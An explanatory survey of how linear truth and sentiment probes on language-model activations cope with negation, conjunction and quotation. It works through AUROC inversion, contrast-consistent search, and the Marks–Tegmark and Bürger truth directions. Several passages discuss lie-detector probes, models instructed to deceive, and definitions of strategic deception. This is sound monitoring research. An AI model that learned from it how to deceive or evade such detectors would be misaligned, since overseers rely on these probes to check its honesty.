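# How linear concept probes handle negation, conjunction, hypotheticals and quotation

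## What is a linear probe, and what should negation do to its score?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to the numbers a neural network computes internally, to find out what information they hold. In a language model, that information might be the sentiment of a review, the intent behind a request, or whether a statement is true. The probe plays no part in the model's computation. Researchers run the model on a text, copy out the numbers and apply a short formula to them. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a probe to each layer of a network and compared the probes to thermometers, which take measurements in many places without changing anything.

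Negation is a hard test for a linear probe. "The film was good" and "The film was not good" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, so a probe's scores on the pair help show whether it tracks the sentence's meaning or only its words.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that many probing studies use, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

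In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the existing vector, so a token's vector at a given layer equals its starting vector plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). This running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. If each word and the full stop take one token, "The film was not good." has six tokens, so a model with 32 layers produces 192 activations. The researcher has to choose which of them to probe.

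The choice of token matters because attention in these models runs only backwards, so the activation at "not" cannot reflect a "good" that comes later. Most studies of truth therefore use the last token, often the full stop. To test this choice, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada. They then swapped in activations, one position and layer at a time, from a run in which the city was Toronto. Swaps at the end of the statement and at its punctuation pushed the model towards answering "TRUE", which suggests that information about the whole statement collects there. The larger LLaMA-2-70B showed this pattern for sentences about cities but not for sentences about Spanish vocabulary. For longer texts, researchers can average the scores of all tokens, a standard baseline in *Building Production-Ready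 Probes For Gemini* (2026).

### The formula, and two ways to fit it

A linear probe computes

score = w · h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. With h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.1, the score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.1 = 0.6. A positive score puts the text in one class and a negative score puts it in the other. Geometrically, w is a direction and the score measures how far along it the activation lies. For a probe of truth, researchers call w a truth direction.

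Researchers usually find w by logistic regression. They collect activations for labelled examples, convert each score z into a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and adjust w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, did this with 1,116 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and kept 478 more for testing. They subtracted the average activation first, which let them drop b.

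A second method needs no fitting, because w is just the average activation of the true sentences minus the average activation of the false ones. Marks and Tegmark argue that this can recover the direction along which the model encodes truth better than logistic regression does. Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, truth moves it along (1, 0), and some unrelated feature, say formality, moves it along (1, 1). A sentence with truth t and formality f then sits at (t + f, f). Logistic regression will lean towards w = (1, −1), which is the better classifier because (t + f) − f = t, so formality cancels out. The difference between the averages is a multiple of (1, 0), the direction along which the model encodes truth.

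The distinction matters for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to see whether its output changes. Marks and Tegmark took directions from sentences about cities and used them to make LLaMA-2-13B label false Spanish translations as true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means a false statement gets as much confidence as a true one, the direction from the difference between means scored 0.77 and the one from logistic regression scored 0.13. In the 70B model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

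Accurate scores show that a linear probe can extract the information from the activation but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not that the model uses it. The probe may also have found another feature that correlated with the label in the training data.

### Reading an AUROC

The usual measure of a probe is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose three true sentences score 2.1, 0.9 and −0.4, and two false ones score 0.3 and −1.2. The true sentence scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs (the exception is −0.4 against 0.3), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

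Multiplying every score by −1 lowers the AUROC to 0.17, because the true sentence now scores higher in only one pair in six. In general, reversing a probe turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a (Jayabahu, 2026, *The Truth Was Never Gone*). An AUROC near 0 therefore means that the probe separates the two classes almost perfectly but ranks them in the wrong order, which is called inversion. Anyone who knows the probe is inverted can flip the sign and have a good probe. At 0.5, flipping the sign doesn't help, because the AUROC stays at 0.5 and the ranking is still no better than guessing.

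AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change it. If a probe has an AUROC of 1 on affirmative sentences and 0 on negated ones, with the same distribution of scores in each group, pooling the two groups in equal numbers gives exactly 0.5. The probe then looks useless, although it separates the classes perfectly in both groups, with the order reversed for negated sentences. Negated sentences therefore need a separate AUROC.

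### The operators

We use "operator" for expressions, such as "not", that change what a sentence asserts without replacing its content. The clause an operator applies to is its embedded content.

| Operator | Example | What becomes of the embedded content |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Paris is not in Italy." | The sentence is true exactly when "Paris is in Italy" is false. |
| Conjunction | "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Spain." | The sentence is true only if both parts are. |
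| Disjunction | "Paris is in France or Dortmund is in Spain." | The sentence is true if at least one part is. |
| Supposition | "Suppose that Paris is in Italy." | The speaker considers the clause without claiming it. |
| Fiction or role-play | "In the novel, Paris is in Italy." | The clause holds inside the story. |
| Quotation | "She said that Paris is in Italy." | The sentence is true if she said so, wherever Paris is. |

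The truth of a sentence built with negation, "and" or "or" depends only on the truth of its parts, so researchers can label thousands of examples by rule. For the other three constructions, they must first decide what the probe should track. In the quotation example, one label could record whether the statement about Paris is true, and another whether she said it.

### Three things a score can do under negation

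Suppose a sentiment probe scores "The film was good" at +2 and "The film was bad" at −2. It could score "The film was not good" in three ways.

The score could drop to around −2, or a little above, since "not good" is milder than "bad". It would then have reversed along with the meaning. If this happens across a large set of negated reviews, labelled by what they mean, the AUROC stays close to 1.

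The score could stay at +2. The probe would then be tracking the embedded content, "good", as though "not" were absent. It would likewise give "The film was not bad" a score of −2, and its AUROC on negated reviews would fall towards 0. The AUROC inverts because the score does not reverse, so the two terms are easy to confuse.

The score could also be near zero, or vary with no relation to either the content or the meaning, which would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

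How negation should change a probe's score depends on the concept. A probe for the topic of cinema should give a sentence and its negation the same score. A sentiment probe's score should reverse, at least roughly, and a truth probe's score should reverse exactly, because a factual statement and its negation cannot both be true.

### Why the probe cannot apply the "not" itself

It might seem that a probe could read the content from one part of the activation and the "not" from another, and combine the two. A linear formula cannot do this. Let c be +1 if the embedded content is true and −1 if it is false, and let n be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. (Whether a sentence is affirmative or negated is its polarity.) The sentence is true when c and n match. If the activation held only these two quantities, the score would be pc + qn + b for some weights p and q, and it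 would have to meet four conditions:

- content true, affirmative: p + q + b > 0
- content false, negated: −p − q + b > 0
- content true, negated: p − q + b < 0
- content false, affirmative: −p + q + b < 0

Adding the first two gives b > 0, and adding the last two gives b < 0, so no choice of weights works. This pattern is called exclusive-or, and Jayabahu relies on the same fact about linear readouts in an experiment on deception. It doesn't help if the model marks negation by adding a fixed "not" vector to the activation, because that shifts the score of every negated sentence by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

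If a single linear probe correctly classifies both affirmative and negated sentences, the activation must contain more than separate features for the content and the negation. The model has already combined the two by that layer and token. Success on negated sentences alone would be much weaker evidence, because a probe trained only on those can learn the content with its sign flipped.

Failure is harder to interpret. The model may combine the relevant information at a later layer, or in a form that no single direction captures. The relevant words may also come after the token being probed. In "Paris is in Italy, she said", the activation at "Italy" cannot reflect "she said", because the model has not yet processed those words.

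### Four things a "truth probe" might track

Even without operators, "truth probe" is ambiguous, because the probe might track whether a sentence is true, whether the model represents it as true, whether the model's own output is a lie, or whether the model means that output to mislead. In ordinary cases, some of these can hold while others don't. Three of the cases below follow examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), and the last comes from Marks and Tegmark.

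| Case | True? | Speaker takes it to be true? | A lie? | Meant to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An honest mistake | No | Yes | No | No |
| A prisoner invents a hiding place for his comrade, who happens to be there | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Asked if she has seen her ex-boyfriend, Mary replies that he has been ill; she saw him last night | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Told to answer incorrectly, a model writes that Paris is in Egypt | No | No | Depends on the definition | No |

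The last row is awkward because philosophers and probe builders use "lie" differently. On the traditional definition in the encyclopedia, a liar states something he believes false and intends the listener to believe it, so actors and novelists do not normally lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) drops the intention and counts any answer that contradicts the model's "default belief" as a lie, so role-played falsehoods are lies too. The default belief is what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, which the paper checks by sampling five answers to each question.

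That check is sensible, but it infers belief from behaviour, and *Did you lie?* (2026) cautions that different states of belief could produce the same behaviour. Intention is even harder to establish. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, and they think it unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character qualifies. One way to aim a probe at intention is to keep the sentence the same and change the instruction before it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) does this with training pairs in which the same sentence about blue whales follows either an instruction to pretend to be honest or an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. A probe cannot separate the two cases by the truth of the sentence, although it could still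 separate them by the wording of the instruction.

Training data often don't determine which of two possible labels a probe has learned. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing" when the two labels agree on every training example. A truth probe trained only on affirmative sentences has this problem with negation. It could have learned the truth of the whole sentence or the truth of its embedded content, which are the same for "Paris is in France", but adding "not" makes them opposites.

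## Why did early truth probes fail on negated statements?

The first classifiers that read truth from a language model's activations did well on affirmative sentences. When researchers added "not" to the same sentences, accuracy often fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

### A classifier trained almost entirely without "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, started from the idea that a model needs to represent whether a sentence is true in order to predict what follows it. After "The sun orbits the Earth", for example, a text is fairly likely to call the claim an old misconception.

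To test the idea, they compiled 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they filled in templates from tables. They made "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" false by replacing the 1 with 34, a value from another row. For scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each.

Their classifier was a small neural network that took the activation at the end of a sentence and returned a probability that the sentence was true. It had three hidden layers, which made it more flexible than a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, to check that what it learned wasn't specific to the training topics. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% for Meta's OPT-6.7B and 83% for Meta's LLaMA-2-7B. Showing OPT-6.7B a few labelled examples and asking it to judge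 the next sentence gave only 54%.

The six topics contained very few negations. Two of the 17 extra sentences that Azaria and Mitchell scored were negated: "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". Both are false, and the classifier gave them low probabilities of being true (0.03 and 0.08), but a classifier that gave every negated sentence a low score would have done just as well on them.

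### The test on negated sentences

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the classifier from that work for LLaMA-30B. They added 10,000 affirmative sentences about capital cities to the training data and read activations from layers 52, 56 and 60 of the model's 60 layers. They also negated sentences from two of the topics, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences were true.

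| Test sentences | Training sentences | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Affirmative, other topics | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts | Affirmative, other topics | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts | Affirmative, all topics, plus negated companies | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | Affirmative, other topics | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated companies | Affirmative, other topics | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
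| Negated companies | Affirmative, all topics, plus negated facts | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

When the training data contained no negation, five of the six results on negated sentences were worse than chance. A classifier that ignored "not" would have done even worse, because it would be wrong on a negated sentence whenever it was right about the original. At layer 56, it would have scored about 18% on negated facts, while the actual classifier scored 37%. Either "not" moved some scores in the right direction, or it pushed most of them towards the same answer, which pulls accuracy towards 50%. AUROC would have helped to distinguish these possibilities, because it doesn't depend on the cut-off between "true" and "false".

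Levinstein and Herrmann then trained the classifier on data more relevant to each test. For negated facts, for example, they used the affirmative versions of those facts and 550 negated sentences about companies. Accuracy rose above chance in every test but never passed 63%. They concluded that the original classifiers had probably learned some other feature that correlated with truth in the training data.

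The training mix is a likely cause of the failure here. Negated sentences made up only about 3% of the data (550, against roughly 16,000 affirmative ones), so a classifier could do well in training while getting most of them wrong. The exclusive-or problem, which stops a linear probe from combining content with polarity, can't be the explanation because a network with hidden layers can compute an exclusive-or.

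### Building negation into the training

By then, one method already made negation part of training. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which finds a probe without true/false labels. The goal was to recover knowledge stored in a model even where the model's output is false and people can't check it.

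CCS relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. It works as follows:

1. For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", write one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". Burns and colleagues call this a contrast pair.
2. Run the model on both texts and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". This is meant to remove the difference that comes merely from the answer word.
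4. Fit a linear probe that turns the two activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the texts are true, choosing its weights to minimise the average of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. That term alone would let the probe output 0.5 every time, and the right-hand term prevents this by rewarding confidence. The loss is 0.25 for a pair scored 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.0025 for a pair scored 0.95 and 0.05.

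Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ doesn't change the CCS loss, so training doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and kept the better result. CCS accuracy therefore can't fall below 50%, and an inverted probe would score as well as a correct one.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. CCS did much worse on GPT-J, at about 62%. GPT-J was the only model in the study with the same left-to-right design as the LLaMA models.

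The contrast pairs in these experiments mostly differed in an answer label, such as "positive" or "negative", rather than in the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on plain sentences paired with their negations, again in LLaMA-30B. The loss was very low, as it should be, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%.

One of their probes, at layer 56, gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.99 and negated sentences 0.01. For a typical pair, the two probabilities sum to 1 and the smaller is close to 0, so the loss is almost 0. But the probe had only learned to detect "not". About half of the affirmative sentences were true, so it was right about half the time.

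Subtracting the averages should have prevented this. It partly does for a linear probe, because both groups then have the same average score before the conversion to probabilities, so the probe can't score every affirmative sentence above every negated one. The probe in the example had a hidden layer, so it could still separate them. But in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of the paper, Levinstein and Herrmann report that linear probes did no better. They reached 53% to 56% accuracy, also with a very low loss, so they must have achieved that loss in some other way.

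*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question that mentions an animal, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for every other question. The probabilities always sum to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero whatever the true answers are.

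The proof does not show that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. With the model Chinchilla-70B, CCS accuracy on the sentiment of the reviews dropped to chance, and in many of the 50 training runs the probe instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more natural variant, each prompt included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", and the probe tracked Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

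Farquhar and colleagues conclude that CCS finds whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. Better normalisation therefore helps only up to a point. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that removing the difference in wording leads CCS to the next most prominent feature, which may not be knowledge either.

### A feature that agrees with truth and then opposes it

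Marks and Tegmark thought the failure was partly due to the data, because some of the earlier sentences were confusing or ambiguous. They built a dataset called cities from 1,496 simple sentences such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan", then negated each one to make a second dataset, neg_cities. In an early version of their study, on Meta's original LLaMA-13B, they compared the direction from false to true sentences in each dataset. At layer 12 the two directions were roughly perpendicular, and probes trained on cities transferred poorly to neg_cities. For sentences of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", the directions were almost exactly opposite.

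Marks and Tegmark considered three explanations. The model might have no truth direction, only features that happen to correlate with truth in a particular dataset. It might have separate truth directions for different kinds of sentence. Or it might have one truth direction along with other features that correlate positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in another. They favour the last explanation, which they call "misalignment from correlational inconsistency".

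For the city sentences, the extra feature could be how closely the model associates the two places. Beijing and China are closely associated both in "Beijing is in China", which is true, and in "Beijing is not in China", which is false.

A small calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose truth moves an activation by 1 to the right and falsehood by 1 to the left. Suppose also that a close association moves it up by a and a weak one moves it down by a. Leaving out any constant shift that "not" adds, the four kinds of sentence sit at these points:

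| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | (1, a) | (−1, −a) |
| Negated | (1, −a) | (−1, a) |

A probe trained on affirmative sentences by subtracting the average false activation from the average true one points along (1, a). It scores true negated sentences 1 − a² and false ones a² − 1. If association is weaker than truth (a < 1), the probe still ranks negated sentences correctly. If the two are equally strong (a = 1), every negated sentence scores 0, and the truth directions of the two datasets are perpendicular, as they were in LLaMA-13B. If association is stronger (a > 1), false negated sentences score higher than true ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences works in all three cases because association cancels out, leaving the average true sentence at (1, 0) and the average false one at (−1, 0).

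The exclusive-or problem doesn't arise here, because the horizontal position already records the truth of the whole sentence.

Marks and Tegmark's results across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B fit this picture. In early layers, the directions for cities and neg_cities were nearly opposite. They then rotated until they were perpendicular and eventually aligned. In terms of the calculation, *a* starts large and shrinks relative to truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model first computes something like close association and later a more abstract feature that works for both affirmative and negated statements.

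If the hypothesis is right, directions learned from sentences and their opposites together should also steer the model better. Marks and Tegmark tested this on LLaMA-13B with false Spanish translations. Without intervention, the model's probability of answering "TRUE" was 0.45 lower than its probability of answering "FALSE". They then added a direction to make the model treat false sentences as true, or subtracted it to make the model treat true sentences as false. The table gives the probability of the intended answer minus that of the other answer after each intervention.

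| Method | Training data | False made to look true | True made to look false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | cities | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Logistic regression | cities and neg_cities | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Difference between averages | cities | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Difference between averages | cities and neg_cities | 0.43 | 0.79 |

Adding the negated sentences helped in every case, though only slightly in the last comparison. Marks and Tegmark treat the results as support for their hypothesis but say that uncertainty remains. The results don't rule out a second direction that depends on polarity, an idea that later work took up.

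CCS also did far better here than in Levinstein and Herrmann's test. After training on pairs from cities and neg_cities, it averaged 84% across all of Marks and Tegmark's test datasets, close to the 86% for the difference between averages and above the 73% for logistic regression. The theorem about its loss still holds, but the feature it found with these sentences at this layer was useful.

### Were the probes reading likelihood?

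Language models are trained to predict text, so their activations should carry information about how likely a text is. True sentences are often more likely than false ones, so the early probes may have detected likelihood instead of truth.

Azaria and Mitchell had compared sentence probability with truth. A sentence's probability depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are, and OPT-6.7B gave the false sentence "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" a higher probability than the true sentence "Jennifer Aniston is a female person". To correct for length and word frequency, they also checked whether a statement was likelier after "It is true that" or after "It is false that". This method was 56% accurate, compared with 71% for their classifier. These results show that raw probability is a poor guide to truth, but the classifier could still have relied partly on likelihood.

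Negated sentences better test whether a probe tracks truth or likelihood, because false ones tend to be more probable than true ones. When Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-13B the words "China is not a country in", its top prediction for the next word was "Asia", which makes the sentence false. In the cities dataset, true sentences are significantly more probable than false ones, but negation reverses this relation. The correlation between truth and the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a sentence was −0.63 for negated sentences about cities and −0.89 for negated sentences about Spanish words. A probe that tracked only likelihood would therefore tend to label true negated sentences as false and false ones as true.

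Marks and Tegmark deliberately trained a probe to distinguish likely from unlikely text, using 10,000 non-factual passages that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. The probe separated true from false statements better than chance on the cities dataset but worse than chance on the negated datasets. Steering the model along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects.

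Likelihood can't fully explain the truth probes' results. The truth of a number comparison has little to do with the probability LLaMA-13B assigns to the sentence, yet probes trained only on number comparisons classified Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy. A likelihood probe also couldn't do well on both cities and neg_cities, because the relationship between likelihood and truth reverses between the two datasets.

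Likelihood could still explain the failure of a probe trained only on affirmative sentences, though. It would produce the same below-chance scores on negated sentences as close association would, so Levinstein and Herrmann's results can't distinguish between the two.

### Is the fault in the data or in probing itself?

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded more generally that the sentences researchers can label confidently enough to train a probe also tend to be easy to verify and widely accepted. In the original data, "true", "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed" would have given nearly the same labels, so a high score couldn't show which of them a probe had learned. This matters most for sentences whose truth nobody knows, which are the ones people would most like to test.

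They argue that training a probe without labels, as CCS does, doesn't solve the problem. Most people usually believe either a sentence or its negation, but not both, so a probe that tracked popular belief would satisfy the CCS loss almost as well as one that tracked truth. Adding more laws of probability to the loss would rule out some properties other than truth but leave many others.

They also question whether even an accurate probe reads a model's beliefs. Suppose an investor has an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. She can forecast well by reversing his tips, but her forecasts are not what he believes. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they hold that a pattern in the activations represents truth only if the model also uses it. Flipping the sign of an inverted probe likewise makes its scores accurate without showing whether or how the model uses the information.

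The steering results partly meet this demand, since they show that moving activations along a truth direction changes the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark concede that they can't rule out the other rival properties, because their sentences are too simple and uncontroversial to separate truth from what people commonly believe.

Another objection to the negation test is that it may have used the wrong layers. Levinstein and Herrmann looked only at late layers because they expected a model to judge truth after processing grammar and meaning. Commenters on their post said middle layers would have been a better choice. Azaria and Mitchell's results support this, since accuracy with LLaMA-2-7B was 83% at layer 16 but 71% at the last layer. Marks and Tegmark worked at layer 12 and had more success with negation, but they also changed the model, the sentences and the type of probe, so we can't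 tell from their results how much the choice of layer mattered.

Levinstein and Herrmann accept that training on more negated sentences would probably produce better probes. Such sentences are easy to make, because the label of a negated sentence follows from the label of the original. No comparable rule produces true sentences that hardly anyone believes, so the part of their objection that concerns those sentences is much harder to answer with more data.

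## Does truth need one direction or two once negation is involved?

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that true and false statements separate within a plane, which takes two directions to describe. The general truth direction, t_G, separates true statements from false ones whatever their polarity. The polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, separates true from false affirmative statements and gives the reverse order for negated ones. The activation at the end of a statement is then roughly

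activation ≈ m + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where m is an average activation, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The formula has no term for the constant shift that "not" adds, but m can absorb it if affirmative and negated statements each have their own average.

Both t_G and t_P have a length as well as a direction, and the length measures how far the feature moves the activation. Suppose t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). Leaving out m, four statements about Paris sit at these points:

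| Statement | τ | p | τ·p | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) |
| Paris is in Italy. | −1 | +1 | −1 | (−1, −2) |
| Paris is not in Italy. | +1 | −1 | −1 | (1, −2) |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 | (−1, 2) |

The horizontal position shows whether the statement is true in all four rows. The vertical position matches this in the first two rows and is reversed in the last two.

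### Fitting the directions, and the TTPD classifier

One can find t_G and t_P by least squares, subtracting the average activation and then choosing the two directions that bring the formula's predictions as close as possible to the real activations. With equal numbers of all four kinds of statement, t_G is half the difference between the average true activation and the average false one. Apart from its length, this is the direction Marks and Tegmark obtained by training on cities and neg_cities together. Bürger and colleagues also explain what mixing the two datasets cancels.

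Their classifier is called TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) sets it out as an algorithm:

1. Subtract the average activation from every activation in the training data.
2. Find the truth direction by least squares.
3. Find a polarity direction by logistic regression, using only the labels "affirmative" and "negated".
4. Project each activation onto the two directions, which reduces it to two numbers.
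5. Classify the statement from a weighted sum of these numbers and a constant.

The polarity direction in step 3 records p, whether the sentence contains a negation, while t_P records τ·p. Several papers use the same name for both. TTPD uses the polarity direction because "not" may shift every negated statement along t_G, and the second number lets the classifier move the cut-off between "true" and "false" to compensate. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), linear probes predicted polarity perfectly in the middle layers.

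Bürger and colleagues report 94% accuracy both on factual statements and on lies that models told in real-world scenarios. Their conference slides give the accuracy on lies as 93.8 ± 1.5% over 52 scenarios. They found the same two-dimensional structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, and call it universal in that sense.

Later users have often kept only t_G. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) classifies statements by the sign of their projection onto t_G, and reaches an AUROC of 0.98 with Gemma-2-9B on activations recorded under instructions to deceive. The paper uses t_G instead of logistic regression because t_G has no settings to tune, whereas the logistic regression direction depends on how strongly the researcher penalises large weights. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fitted t_G to Qwen3-32B with sentences about cities, Spanish translations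 and the negations of both. They then finetuned copies of the model on documents that described AI users as, for example, helpful or exploitative. Each copy's activations for the claims it had trained on lay further towards "true" than its activations for the rival claims. The result also held when they negated the claims, which they could not have checked with a probe trained only on affirmative sentences.

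One direction is enough to detect truth if the researcher finds it using both affirmative and negated statements. The second direction explains what goes wrong when the training statements are all affirmative.

### What t_P records

The product τ·p is +1 for true affirmative statements and false negated ones, so it is an exclusive-or of truth and negation. The table shows a simpler way to describe the direction t_P, which records whether the embedded content is true, ignoring any "not". "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both have τ·p = +1 because both have the true embedded content "Paris is in France".

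If the truth of a statement and its polarity are taken as the basic features, the truth of its content is their exclusive-or. In the four conditions that no linear probe could meet, the basic features are instead the truth of the content and the polarity, so the truth of the statement is the exclusive-or. A model reading "Paris is not in France" plausibly starts from the content, and must then compute t_G non-linearly.

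Marks and Tegmark propose a feature that tracks how closely the model associates two places. In sentences about cities, it has the same pattern of signs as the second feature in the two-direction account, so the model need not treat the content as "true" in any strong sense. The two accounts therefore make the same predictions for these sentences and differ mainly in what they call the second feature.

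More generally, language models may compute the exclusive-or of almost any two features they represent. An experiment with LLaMA-2-13B gives this some support. It put "Alice:" in front of half of the city sentences and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. At layer 14, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether a text met exactly one of two conditions, beginning with "Alice:" or containing "not". The model has no obvious use for this information. Having thousands of dimensions doesn't explain the result, because the probe's accuracy fell to about 75% when the model's weights were shuffled. A probe can reach 75% by detecting whether a text meets at least one of the conditions, which matches the exclusive-or in three cases out of four.

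If models represented the exclusive-or of every pair of features as strongly as the features themselves, linear probes would rarely transfer. A truth probe trained only on "Alice" sentences would learn truth and the exclusive-or of truth and speaker in equal parts. On "Bob" sentences the exclusive-or would change sign, the two parts would cancel, and the probe would do no better than chance. In the experiment, truth probes trained on "Alice" sentences worked well on "Bob" sentences, but transfer from affirmative to negated sentences was worse.

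We therefore need to compare the length of the direction for an exclusive-or with the length of the direction for truth. In the same activations, the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not" accounted for much less variation than "not" itself. It may be a by-product of the model processing one feature slightly differently when the other is present, since a probe can pick up even a small difference if it is systematic. The exclusive-or of truth and negation, however, has an ordinary meaning, which is whether the sentence's content is true, leaving aside any "not". The model needs something like it to interpret the sentence, so we can expect t_P to be long without assuming the sweeping hypothesis.

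By the same reasoning, t_G may also be a mixture, for example of truth and the exclusive-or of truth and being in French. If all the training sentences were in English, we couldn't detect this from them, and the direction would fail on French text just as a probe trained on affirmative statements fails on negated ones. Ruling out every such mixture would require testing t_G on every kind of text. But t_G was learned from short sentences on a few topics, all ending in a full stop, and it also works on new topics, new kinds of statement and other punctuation marks, which is evidence against a serious problem.

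### Why the probe inverts, guesses or succeeds

The formula makes it possible to work out when a probe trained on affirmative statements will fail. For these statements p = 1, so the activation is m + τ(t_G + t_P). The difference between the averages of the true and false statements is a multiple of t_G + t_P, and nothing in the data can separate the two parts. Take this sum as the probe's direction and subtract m from the activations. An affirmative statement then scores

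τ · |t_G + t_P|²

which is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. A negated statement sits at τ(t_G − t_P) and scores

τ · (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = τ · (|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

because the two cross terms cancel. This holds whatever the angle between t_G and t_P.

If t_G is longer than t_P, true negated statements score higher than false ones, though the gap is narrower than for affirmative statements. If the lengths are equal, every negated statement scores zero, so the probe can't separate true from false. If t_P is longer, false negated statements score higher than true ones. In the table of Paris sentences, |t_G|² − |t_P|² = 1 − 4 = −3, so the true statement "Paris is not in Italy" scores −3 and the false statement "Paris is not in France" scores +3. The earlier calculation with truth and close association was a special case, with t_G of length 1 and t_P of length a.

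Data from a small model support this. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, wrote each fact in all four forms and recorded activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B. At layer 14, a direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction t_G had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements.

Vicidomini also measured the cosine of the angle between the truth direction for affirmative statements and the one for negated statements, and found −0.415. A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they are opposite. In the formula these directions are t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P, so their cosine has the same sign as |t_G|² − |t_P|². Because it is negative, t_P is longer than t_G, which is the condition for inversion. If t_G and t_P are also perpendicular,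 t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

A further result points the same way. Vicidomini took pairs of statements that differed in one content word, such as "star" and "planet", so that one was true and the other false. Some pairs were affirmative and some negated. The procedure subtracted one activation in each pair from the other and found the direction along which these differences were largest, without using the polarity labels. At layer 15, this direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. The formula predicts this when t_P is longer than t_G. The differences are multiples of t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P, and if t_G and t_P are perpendicular, a balanced mixture of these varies most along the longer one.

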